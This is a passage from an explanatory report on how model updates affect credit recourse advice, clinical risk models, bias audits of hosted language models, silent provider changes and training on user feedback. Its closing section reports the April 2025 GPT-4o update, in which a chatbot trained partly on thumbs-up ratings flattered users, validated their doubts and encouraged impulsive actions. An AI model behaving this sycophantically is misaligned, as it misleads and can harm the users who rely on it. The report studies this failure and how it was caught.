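| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No recourse found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

No type of model avoided failures on all three datasets, and high accuracy did not prevent them. The logistic regression on bail records was 94% accurate before the update and 95% after it, yet almost all the advice based on it failed. The method used to generate the advice mattered as much as the model. On the corrected credit data, the first method's advice for the support vector machine never failed, while a second method's always did. The student results are the least relevant to ordinary updates, because each country had fewer than 130 students and few organisations would replace a model with one trained abroad.

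Counterfactuals, which describe changes to an input that would alter a model's decision, can fail after retraining even without new data. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, retrained neural networks 100 times with different random starting values, and another 100 times with one random record removed. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records from the scoring company FICO, 61% of the counterfactuals requiring the smallest changes failed after a change of starting values and 55% after the removal of one record. On Taiwanese credit data, the figures were 72% and 27%. A different search method recommended larger changes on HELOC, and its counterfactuals failed only 11% and 4% of the time.

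A lender may also have to remove records because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data deleted. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, searched for the few deletions that would invalidate the most advice given to other people. On HELOC and law-school records, about five deletions could invalidate up to 95% of the advice from linear models. For an approximation of a very wide neural network, it took about nine. Deleting unusual records that the model fitted badly invalidated the most advice.

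These are worst cases, and random deletions did far less damage. Following the advice would also bring people only just to the approval threshold, so a tiny fall in everyone's score could invalidate nearly all of it. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show how far people fell short of approval.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested the same advice against eight kinds of update, including new training samples, new network designs and small random changes to the weights. They used four datasets and 1,000 altered networks for each. Averaged across the datasets, no kind of update changed more than 5% of ordinary predictions. Yet 48% of the plain counterfactuals on HELOC failed. The share of changed predictions covers all applicants, most of whom are far from the cut-off, whereas people who follow minimal advice end up right beside it. An auditor who finds that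 two versions rarely disagree therefore learns very little about whether earlier advice still works.

### The price of robust advice

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, a method that looks for a low-effort change that would still lead to approval under the worst shift of the model's weights within set limits. In the lender's case, if either weight might fall by 0.2, the applicant has to satisfy $1.8a+0.8b\ge10$, which means raising $a$ by about 1.22 instead of the 0.5 originally advised. The actual update required an increase of only 0.72, so most of the extra effort would have guarded against a larger shift that didn't occur.

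Upadhyay and colleagues compared ROAR with plain counterfactuals on the German credit correction, on 2,102 Californian small-business loans from 1989 to 2012, and on data about students at two Portuguese schools. They measured the size of each suggested change as the total change across all inputs, after scaling.

| Data and model | Plain advice that still worked | Cost | ROAR advice that still worked | Cost |
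|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
| German credit, neural network | 47% | 0.55 | 72% | 1.83 |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Business loans, neural network | 52% | 3.78 | 97% | 4.90 |
| Students, logistic regression | 29% | 8.37 | 67% | 10.88 |
| Students, neural network | 48% | 10.09 | 97% | 21.05 |

In five of the six rows, robust advice required changes 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those from the plain search. In the other row the robust change was smaller, which suggests that the plain search had missed the smallest change. For the neural network on German credit, 22% of ROAR's advice didn't work even on the original model.

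The costs are less certain than the survival rates. *RecourseBench* (2026), a project that repeats published recourse experiments, reproduced 36 of 72 ROAR measurements to within 15% of the original values. Survival rates generally matched, but one of the two cost measures often did not. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR recommended changes up to 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, the average recommended change was larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data, which is too large for anyone to follow.

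Rawal and colleagues' theory predicts that advice fails more often when it recommends smaller changes, but in Black and colleagues' experiments the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in failure. A larger change may not be safer because a neural network can have several separate regions of approval, so moving away from one boundary may bring an applicant closer to another. Black and colleagues instead look near an existing counterfactual for a point where the network's confidence is high and its output changes slowly. On the German credit dataset, this cut the failure rate from 56% to 6% when the network was retrained from different starting values, with changes about 1.4 times as large. On HELOC it eliminated these failures, but the changes were about 15 times as large.

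Kostrzewa and Zięba found that robust advice required less extra effort on HELOC. RobX, a method that moves advice towards real approved cases in stable regions, produced counterfactuals that nearly always survived retraining, but they required 2.2 times as much effort as plain ones. Average effort divided by the share of people who succeed is similar for the two, at 0.84 for plain advice and 0.96 for RobX. However, about half the people who follow plain advice get nothing for their effort.

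Advice with a formal guarantee could still become invalid after retraining. On breast-cancer data, 94% of one method's advice stayed valid after the small weight changes its guarantee covers, but only 11% did after the model was retrained from new starting values. A lender therefore needs to know what kind of update it is likely to make before choosing a method.

### When many applicants follow the advice

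Advice can also change the data that the next model learns from. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model favours applicants with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree teaches skills, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of having them, and a script can fake it. If many rejected applicants follow advice to be more active, activity stops indicating skill. The retrained model then ignores it and rejects them again.

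In a simulation based on college admissions data, König and colleagues retrained a model partly on applicants who had followed its advice. Acceptance among those applicants fell by nearly 80% both when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals and when it came from a method that took account of cause and effect but still aimed only to change the prediction. Acceptance didn't fall when the advice aimed to make people better qualified. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change the consequence than the cause, so the size of the drop shows what can happen and isn't an estimate for real admissions.

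Even advice to change a real cause can fail. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The rejected applicants all lack a degree and tend to be less able to work independently, a trait the model can't observe directly. If they all get degrees, only 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with that profile, including people who would have had a degree anyway.

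### The same refusal for different reasons

Attributions can change even when the decision stays the same. Suppose savings ($a$) and job stability ($b$) have equal values for nearly everyone. The rules $2a+b$ and $a+2b$ then give nearly everyone the same score and are equally accurate, and retraining might produce either. The applicant at (3, 3) scores 9 and is refused under both rules, but the first attributes −2 points to savings and the second attributes −2 to job stability. Raising savings by 0.5 would get the applicant approved under the first rule but not under the second, where the score would be only 9.5.

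Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete (ranking every input) all at once. If two equally good models rely on a pair of inputs in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of the pair is wrong about one of the models. Ranking the pair separately for each model makes the ranking unstable, and declaring a tie makes it incomplete.

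Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of input importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. In credit data, income and the ratio of debt to income are often strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues report that over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. In their survey, they ranked inputs by importance across all cases, so the 68% is not the share of individual refusal notices that would change.

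One proposal is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, which brings reversals below 1% but reports inputs as tied when the data can't separate them. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also found that combining models made their explanations agree more. Combining models works best if the lender also makes its decisions with the combined model. If it decides with one model and explains with the average of 25, the stated reasons may not be those of the model that refused the applicant.

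An auditor who compares attributions over time must allow for this instability. For example, savings might rank first in the March audit and job stability first a year later. If either is equally likely to rank first after each retraining, the top reason would differ between audits half the time even if the lender had retrained on the same data. The auditor can ask the lender to retrain the March model several times with different seeds, and treat a later change as meaningful only if it exceeds the variation among those copies. *RoSHAP* (2026) similarly estimates a distribution of attributions from resampled data. Grouping correlated inputs also helps, because "savings and job stability together" may be a stable reason when neither is stable alone.

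*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that even a real difference in attributions isn't conclusive evidence that two models work differently inside. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, found that the stability of explanations when data shifts depends on the size of the shift, the curvature of the model, and how strongly training penalises large weights. The lender directly controls that penalty, and so has some control over how stable the explanations are.

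Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions are an unreliable way to check whether a model uses an input as a stand-in for race or sex. If that input is correlated with others, its rank may depend on the seed. An auditor can instead compare approval or error rates between groups, which doesn't require dividing the credit for a score among correlated inputs.

### Which version a lender must explain

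When a refused applicant asks for reasons after an update, the lender could explain the version that made the decision or the one now in use. The closest EU authority is the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, her credit score was in fact good.

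The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's summary of the ruling, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, says the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied in practice but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The judgment also suggests that a company might meet its duty by showing how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

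Although the case wasn't about retraining, its reasoning supports explaining the version that made the decision. A customer can't challenge a refusal in March using an explanation of a model that the company installed in April. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also supports this approach. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including credit scoring. The person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the article doesn't mention later versions.

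An explanation of the old version may be useless to an applicant who wants to try again. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the notices that US law requires lenders to send when they refuse credit. The notices must give the factors "actually considered or scored", which suggests explaining the version that made the decision. But they should also help people correct errors and improve their applications, and for that people need to know about the version that will assess them next.

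The lender can serve both purposes by giving two dated statements, one with the reasons for the refusal and one with the changes that would lead to approval today. It can provide the first only if it has kept the old version of the model. The changes in the second are not guaranteed to lead to approval later, because the lender may retrain again before the applicant returns. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out that an explanation given before a decision can describe only how the system works, not the reasons for that decision. Advice about a future application is therefore partly a forecast of the lender's next model.

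### Whether to honour earlier advice

Rawal and colleagues argue that a lender must approve anyone who has fully carried out its recommendations. People may have spent months and a lot of money following them, and a lender that breaks its promise loses credibility. In the worked example, honouring the recommendations would mean approving the applicant at (3.5, 3) despite the new score of 9.6.

The strength of this argument depends on why the lender retrained. If the new model differs only because of a random seed, the lender has little reason to think the applicant is a worse risk than before. But if the lender retrained because people with the same savings and job stability now default more often, honouring the old advice may mean making loans that borrowers can't repay. Honouring advice is also harder to justify if applicants improved their scores without becoming better able to repay.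 König and colleagues therefore recommend giving only advice that can improve a person's actual qualification.

A lender could promise to honour its advice for, say, six months, unless the applicant's estimated risk has risen above a stated limit. The main alternative, robust advice, shifts the burden of updates to applicants, who must all do more in case the model changes. Honouring the original advice leaves that burden with the lender, which controls when to retrain. It also gives the lender repayment records for some people whom the new model would refuse, though not for a random sample of them.

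## Repeated measurements of models in use

Replaying old records through a model shows how quickly its performance declines, but not how it performs once staff depend on it. Some researchers have therefore tracked models that hospitals were already using, and others have asked hosted language models the same questions on different dates. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every clinical model as having an expiry date, which is usually unrecorded.

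### Ranking, stated risks and alert volume

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) scores more than five million patients for their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of the score, with its original weights, to patients from each year between 2016 and 2020. The AUC stayed stable, but the share of flagged patients who were then hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimate that false alarms rose by 18,288.

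Their yearly figures, converted here to patients per 10,000, show where the extra false alarms came from.

| Per 10,000 veterans | Scored in 2016 | Scored in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised or died within 90 days | 376 | 297 |
| Flagged as high risk | 999 | 999 |
| Flagged, then hospitalised or died | 182 | 142 |
| **Share of cases flagged** | **48%** | **48%** |
| **Share of alerts that were right** | **18%** | **14%** |

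The score identified the same share of cases in both years. Several VA offices flag the top tenth of scores, so when fewer patients are hospitalised or die, the number of alerts stays the same and more of them must be false. A refitted model that ranked patients equally well would have had the same problem. Most of the decline had happened by March 2020, when COVID-19 had barely reached US hospitals, although Kolla and colleagues emphasise the pandemic. For the patients at highest risk, however, the predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes.

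The VA also uses the flags to check its own care by measuring the share of high-risk patients who see a palliative-care team. Kolla and colleagues calculated a version of this figure, which barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the patients who saw the team, the share who survived 90 days without being hospitalised rose from 61% to 69%, which an auditor who saw only the first figure would have missed.

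A model's predicted risks can also become inaccurate before its ranking does. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their cut-offs. The calibration slope is 1 when a model's predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. Below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. For a sepsis warning system, the slope fell from 0.99 before release to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that, while the AUC went from 0.80 to 0.79 and then 0.75. For an imaging system, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 but the slope fell only to 0.89, so an operator can't assume that calibration will worsen before ranking does.

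In the sepsis system, the calibration slope was lower when more inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results that hadn't arrived when the model ran. The slope had almost no association with changes in patients' demographics. This is only weak evidence that missing data lowered the slope, because missing data and poor calibration may both have grown for some other reason. If late results are the cause, the hospital should repair its data supply before it considers refitting the model. It can count missing inputs without waiting for patients' outcomes.

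An AI system can raise the wrong number of alerts from its first day in use even when it ranks cases well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two screening services where an AI system had an AUC of 0.98, the same as in earlier tests. At first it marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers used local data to reset the cut-offs, without retraining the system, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The women screened varied a lot from week to week, so some of the fall may be chance, and recall rates alone don't show whether the higher cut-offs missed cancers.

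Regular retraining improved calibration in a simulation based on a children's emergency department. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a Brier score of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none, where lower is better.

### The Epic sepsis model after its revision

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that used the same fixed formula everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals train on their own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

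Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With cut-offs set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

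The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the new version gives no reliable score in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to about 42% of all cases there.

The study shows that the revision helped, but not how much of the improvement came from local training, because all four health systems tuned the model and Epic had also changed its type and design. The comparison may also favour the new version, because Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert can prompt a doctor to place. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely. Alerts that lead to successful treatment can distort the results in the other direction. *Post-Market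 Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes using causal inference to correct for this.

Local tuning makes the model harder to audit as a single product. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the same score means different things in different places. Hospitals also use different versions. Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still using the old one. An audit of the Epic sepsis model at one hospital may therefore reveal little about the model at another.

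### Updates and the gaps between groups

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how updating models affects the gaps between groups over time. They built three models that imitate a widely used surgical risk calculator, trained them on VA operations from 2013, and tested them every quarter until 2023 on 1.57 million later operations. In a parallel run, a monitor tracked calibration for all patients together. When it raised an alarm, a program used recent data to adjust the predicted risks. The program adjusted the model of deaths after surgery twice, the pneumonia model four times and the hospital readmission model six times.

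Without updates, the accuracy gap between men and women grew for all three outcomes. Updating almost reversed the growth for readmissions, slowed it for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained.

The gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the two became more alike. Updating improved calibration for both, but more for men, which left a wider gap than in the original model. An auditor who compared only the gaps would therefore have preferred the original. Men had 91% of the operations, so the monitor mostly reflected their results. Davis and colleagues tested many measures and call their findings exploratory,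 but even a few such cases show that a hospital can't assume an update that improves overall performance will also be fair.

### Version drift and product drift

Unlike a hospital that tunes its own model, a company that sends questions to a hosted language model may not know when the provider changes something. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made this problem widely known in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code.

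Critics objected that some of the measured losses reflected a change of format, not a loss of ability. If a test runs each reply directly as a program, correct code fails when the model puts formatting marks around it. The same change can break a customer's software that runs replies directly, but a short script that removes the marks would fix the problem. Comparing two dates also misses any changes between them. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore tested ChatGPT monthly and daily, with questions drawn from 21 benchmarks.

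*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a hosted model can change while its customer does nothing. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it serves the model, for example by altering the hardware settings or a safety filter. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model with a new filter and the same weights. In *product drift*, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers could keep using the old name and could learn of the switch from Google's changelog, but not from the model's replies.

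### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini ran the same audit three times over 13 months, in September 2025 and in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. In each request, Facchini asked a language model to act as a venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The profiles covered two sexes, six origins and six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology as non-elite. With three names for each combination of sex and origin, there were 216 profiles. Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, so one run on one pitch took 5,400 requests.

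Of the four models audited in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original identifier in September 2026. With byte-for-byte identical prompts, its average advantage for elite graduates had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 in standard deviations, the measure Facchini mainly uses. Founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more than White Americans in 2025 but no longer received more in 2026.

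A joint test of nine such effects found a change that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). But once Facchini accounted for differences between individual names and for the number of tests, no single effect had clearly changed. The evidence is therefore good that the model's answers changed in some way, but weaker for any particular change. Five weeks later, the elite advantage was almost the same, at 0.38.

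Facchini then compared each 2025 model with the one its provider offered a year later. The table shows how much more elite graduates received on average, with refusals counted as zero.

| Provider | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day, so the passage of time can't explain the difference between them, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Only DeepSeek's change remained significant under the strictest correction. The form of DeepSeek's bias also changed. The original model funded elite graduates slightly more often (a gap of 7 percentage points) and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them far more often (a gap of 33 points) but gave them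 only €9,403 more. If a regulator had limited the gap in amounts among funded founders, the new model would have looked much fairer.

Whether Mistral's gap shrank or grew depends on the unit. It shrank in euros but grew from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, because the successor's amounts varied less overall.

In October 2026, six models judged pitches for six other businesses, including a bookkeeping tool and a marketplace for children's clothes. The elite advantage held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the pitch. For Mistral's model, the largest advantage was 2.7 times the smallest.

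The October runs also make the twelve-month comparison harder to interpret. In five weeks, the advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes are larger than GPT-4.1's change over twelve months. Because Facchini reran each model only once, nobody can tell whether the providers changed something or the models vary that much from run to run.

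### Notice periods and evidence anchoring

Facchini also read the public documents and contracts of the five providers in the study and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek model. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. The promises of advance notice were in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
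|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Withdrawn from Together AI's shared service on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date published |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises 60 days. Even six months' notice would be shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a hiring audit. These notice periods apply only to model retirements. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and these changes can alter a model's output, but the documentation doesn't date them.

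Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of *evidence anchoring*, in which how long an audit stays useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class, and on who controls changes to the model. A lender that runs its own scorecard decides when an audit finding stops being valid. If a bias is common to most language models and a provider controls the one in use, the bias persists while the evidence about it goes out of date. Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, or giving customers back some control through stable versions, binding notice of changes and a record in each reply of which model produced it.

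The evidence that audits expire is stronger than the evidence that the biases they find persist. Three of the four audited models became unavailable within a year, at least through the service Facchini had used, and their successors' results differed. That finding doesn't depend on the venture-capital task, but the evidence for persistence does. Facchini chose the elite advantage because it was large and present in every model, so it was more likely to last than a bias chosen at random. The smaller advantage for French names in GPT-4.1 disappeared. Auditing a class of models also can't guarantee anything about its next member. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no elite advantage on a pitch about saving energy in buildings.

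How long an audit stays valid also depends on how precise its claim was. After a year, GPT-4.1 still favoured elite graduates, but no longer by about €17,000. Facchini's tests rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations or more in the elite advantage, so an auditor who had set that tolerance in advance could have kept the finding. The tolerance is therefore part of the audit's temporal validity, as it is in the formal guarantees for updates.

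The study has other weaknesses. Facchini formulated the theory after collecting most of the data for the first two comparisons, and was the only person to code the providers' documents, with help from a language model. The 2025 replies don't record which model produced them, so the only evidence is the saved program and, for three of the models, billing records. The study also tests only one of the theory's combinations, a shared bias in a model that someone else controls.

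### Detecting a silent change from outside

Customers who are not told about a model change can still test for one. Language models choose each word partly at random, so a single different reply doesn't show that the model has changed. The basic method is to send the same prompts with the same settings on two dates, then use a two-sample test to check whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats several auditing tasks as versions of this problem and provides a million replies from five models for checking such tests, including replies from compressed and watermarked copies. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of text features. It also covers the case where the provider switches models while the tester is still collecting replies, which makes the second sample a mixture of replies from both models.

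If the provider claims to serve a model whose weights are public, the tester can run a copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this approach. The tester generates many replies to a prompt with the local copy, scores them along with the provider's reply, and notes where the provider's reply ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

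The number of requests needed depends on what the tester wants to know. With 5,400 requests on each date and a 5% false-alarm rate, Facchini had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 standard deviations in GPT-4.1's elite advantage. This calculation assumes that every request is independent. Allowing for differences between names raises the smallest detectable change to 0.18 standard deviations.

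A tester who only wants to know whether anything has changed can use far fewer replies. Some providers return the probability of each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), so the tester can track these probabilities for a few fixed prompts instead of estimating them from thousands of replies. For providers that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, which searches for prompts where the leading candidates are almost tied.

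Small changes to a model are easier to detect when two tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an update raises the odds of the first by half. If the tokens were tied, the first token's share rises from 50% to 60%, and the tester needs about 390 replies on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the change at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the first token already had a 99% share, its share rises to only 99.3%, and the tester needs about 12,000 replies on each date. In experiments, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

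A tester who checks every day needs a stricter significance level than 5%, because false alarms accumulate. A true alarm may also be irrelevant to the audit. For example, a change in how the model formats code would set off an alarm without affecting its investment decisions. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore to repeat the audit, or its most important part.

### Quality lost through serving faults

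Providers can also change a model's answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse for weeks.

- **Routing.** From 5 August, the company's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
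- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting installed on 25 August occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies.
- **Word selection.** New code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

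Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline. The company explains that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem. User complaints prompted the investigation but were confusing because the faults overlapped and most requests were unaffected. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems.

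An outside tester would also have had trouble detecting the faults. If a fault affects only a share $s$ of requests, its average effect shrinks in proportion, and the number of replies needed to detect it grows by roughly $1/s^2$. A test that needs 100 replies to detect a fault in every request would need about 3,900 if the fault affected 16% of requests, and 1.6 million if it affected 0.8%. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so one tester might have seen the fault repeatedly and another never. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, and the other two faults didn't occur. Even with an exact version identifier, an auditor couldn't have told which answers were affected, because healthy and faulty servers ran the same model under the same name. The log would also have to record the platform, the server and the software it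 was running.

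## Company reports and controlled tests of training on user feedback

Anthropic's faults were accidents in the systems around its models, but companies also change language models on purpose by retraining them. Some train the next version on users' reactions to the current one, which creates a feedback loop. A chatbot company can get a reaction within seconds, whereas a lender waits a year to learn whether a loan was a mistake. But the reaction shows whether the user liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it helped.

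### Turning reactions into a reward

The usual method for training on user feedback is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a program assigns the answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The company has to decide how to turn each user reaction into a reward.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published a simple example. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

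$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. (The reward Cursor really uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion.) The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Programmers mainly gained fewer interruptions.

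Chatbot users rate very few answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart. The researchers therefore trained a second model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, and used its predictions as the reward.

All these signals can mislead. Han and colleagues found that people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, and that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since few people react well to being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier hardly helped. An edit may stay in the code because it is correct or because the programmer hasn't found the bug yet. An annoyed follow-up message is good evidence that something went wrong, but users who give up don't send one, and users who believe a false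 answer have no reason to complain.

Meta chose the heart partly because it was associated with retention. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may keep using a chatbot that isn't good for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

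The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI normally tests many such changes separately, combines them in a single model and tests that model again before release.

The combined model did well in offline evaluations, including most of those on behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect flattery of ordinary users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their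 impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff then spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

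OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

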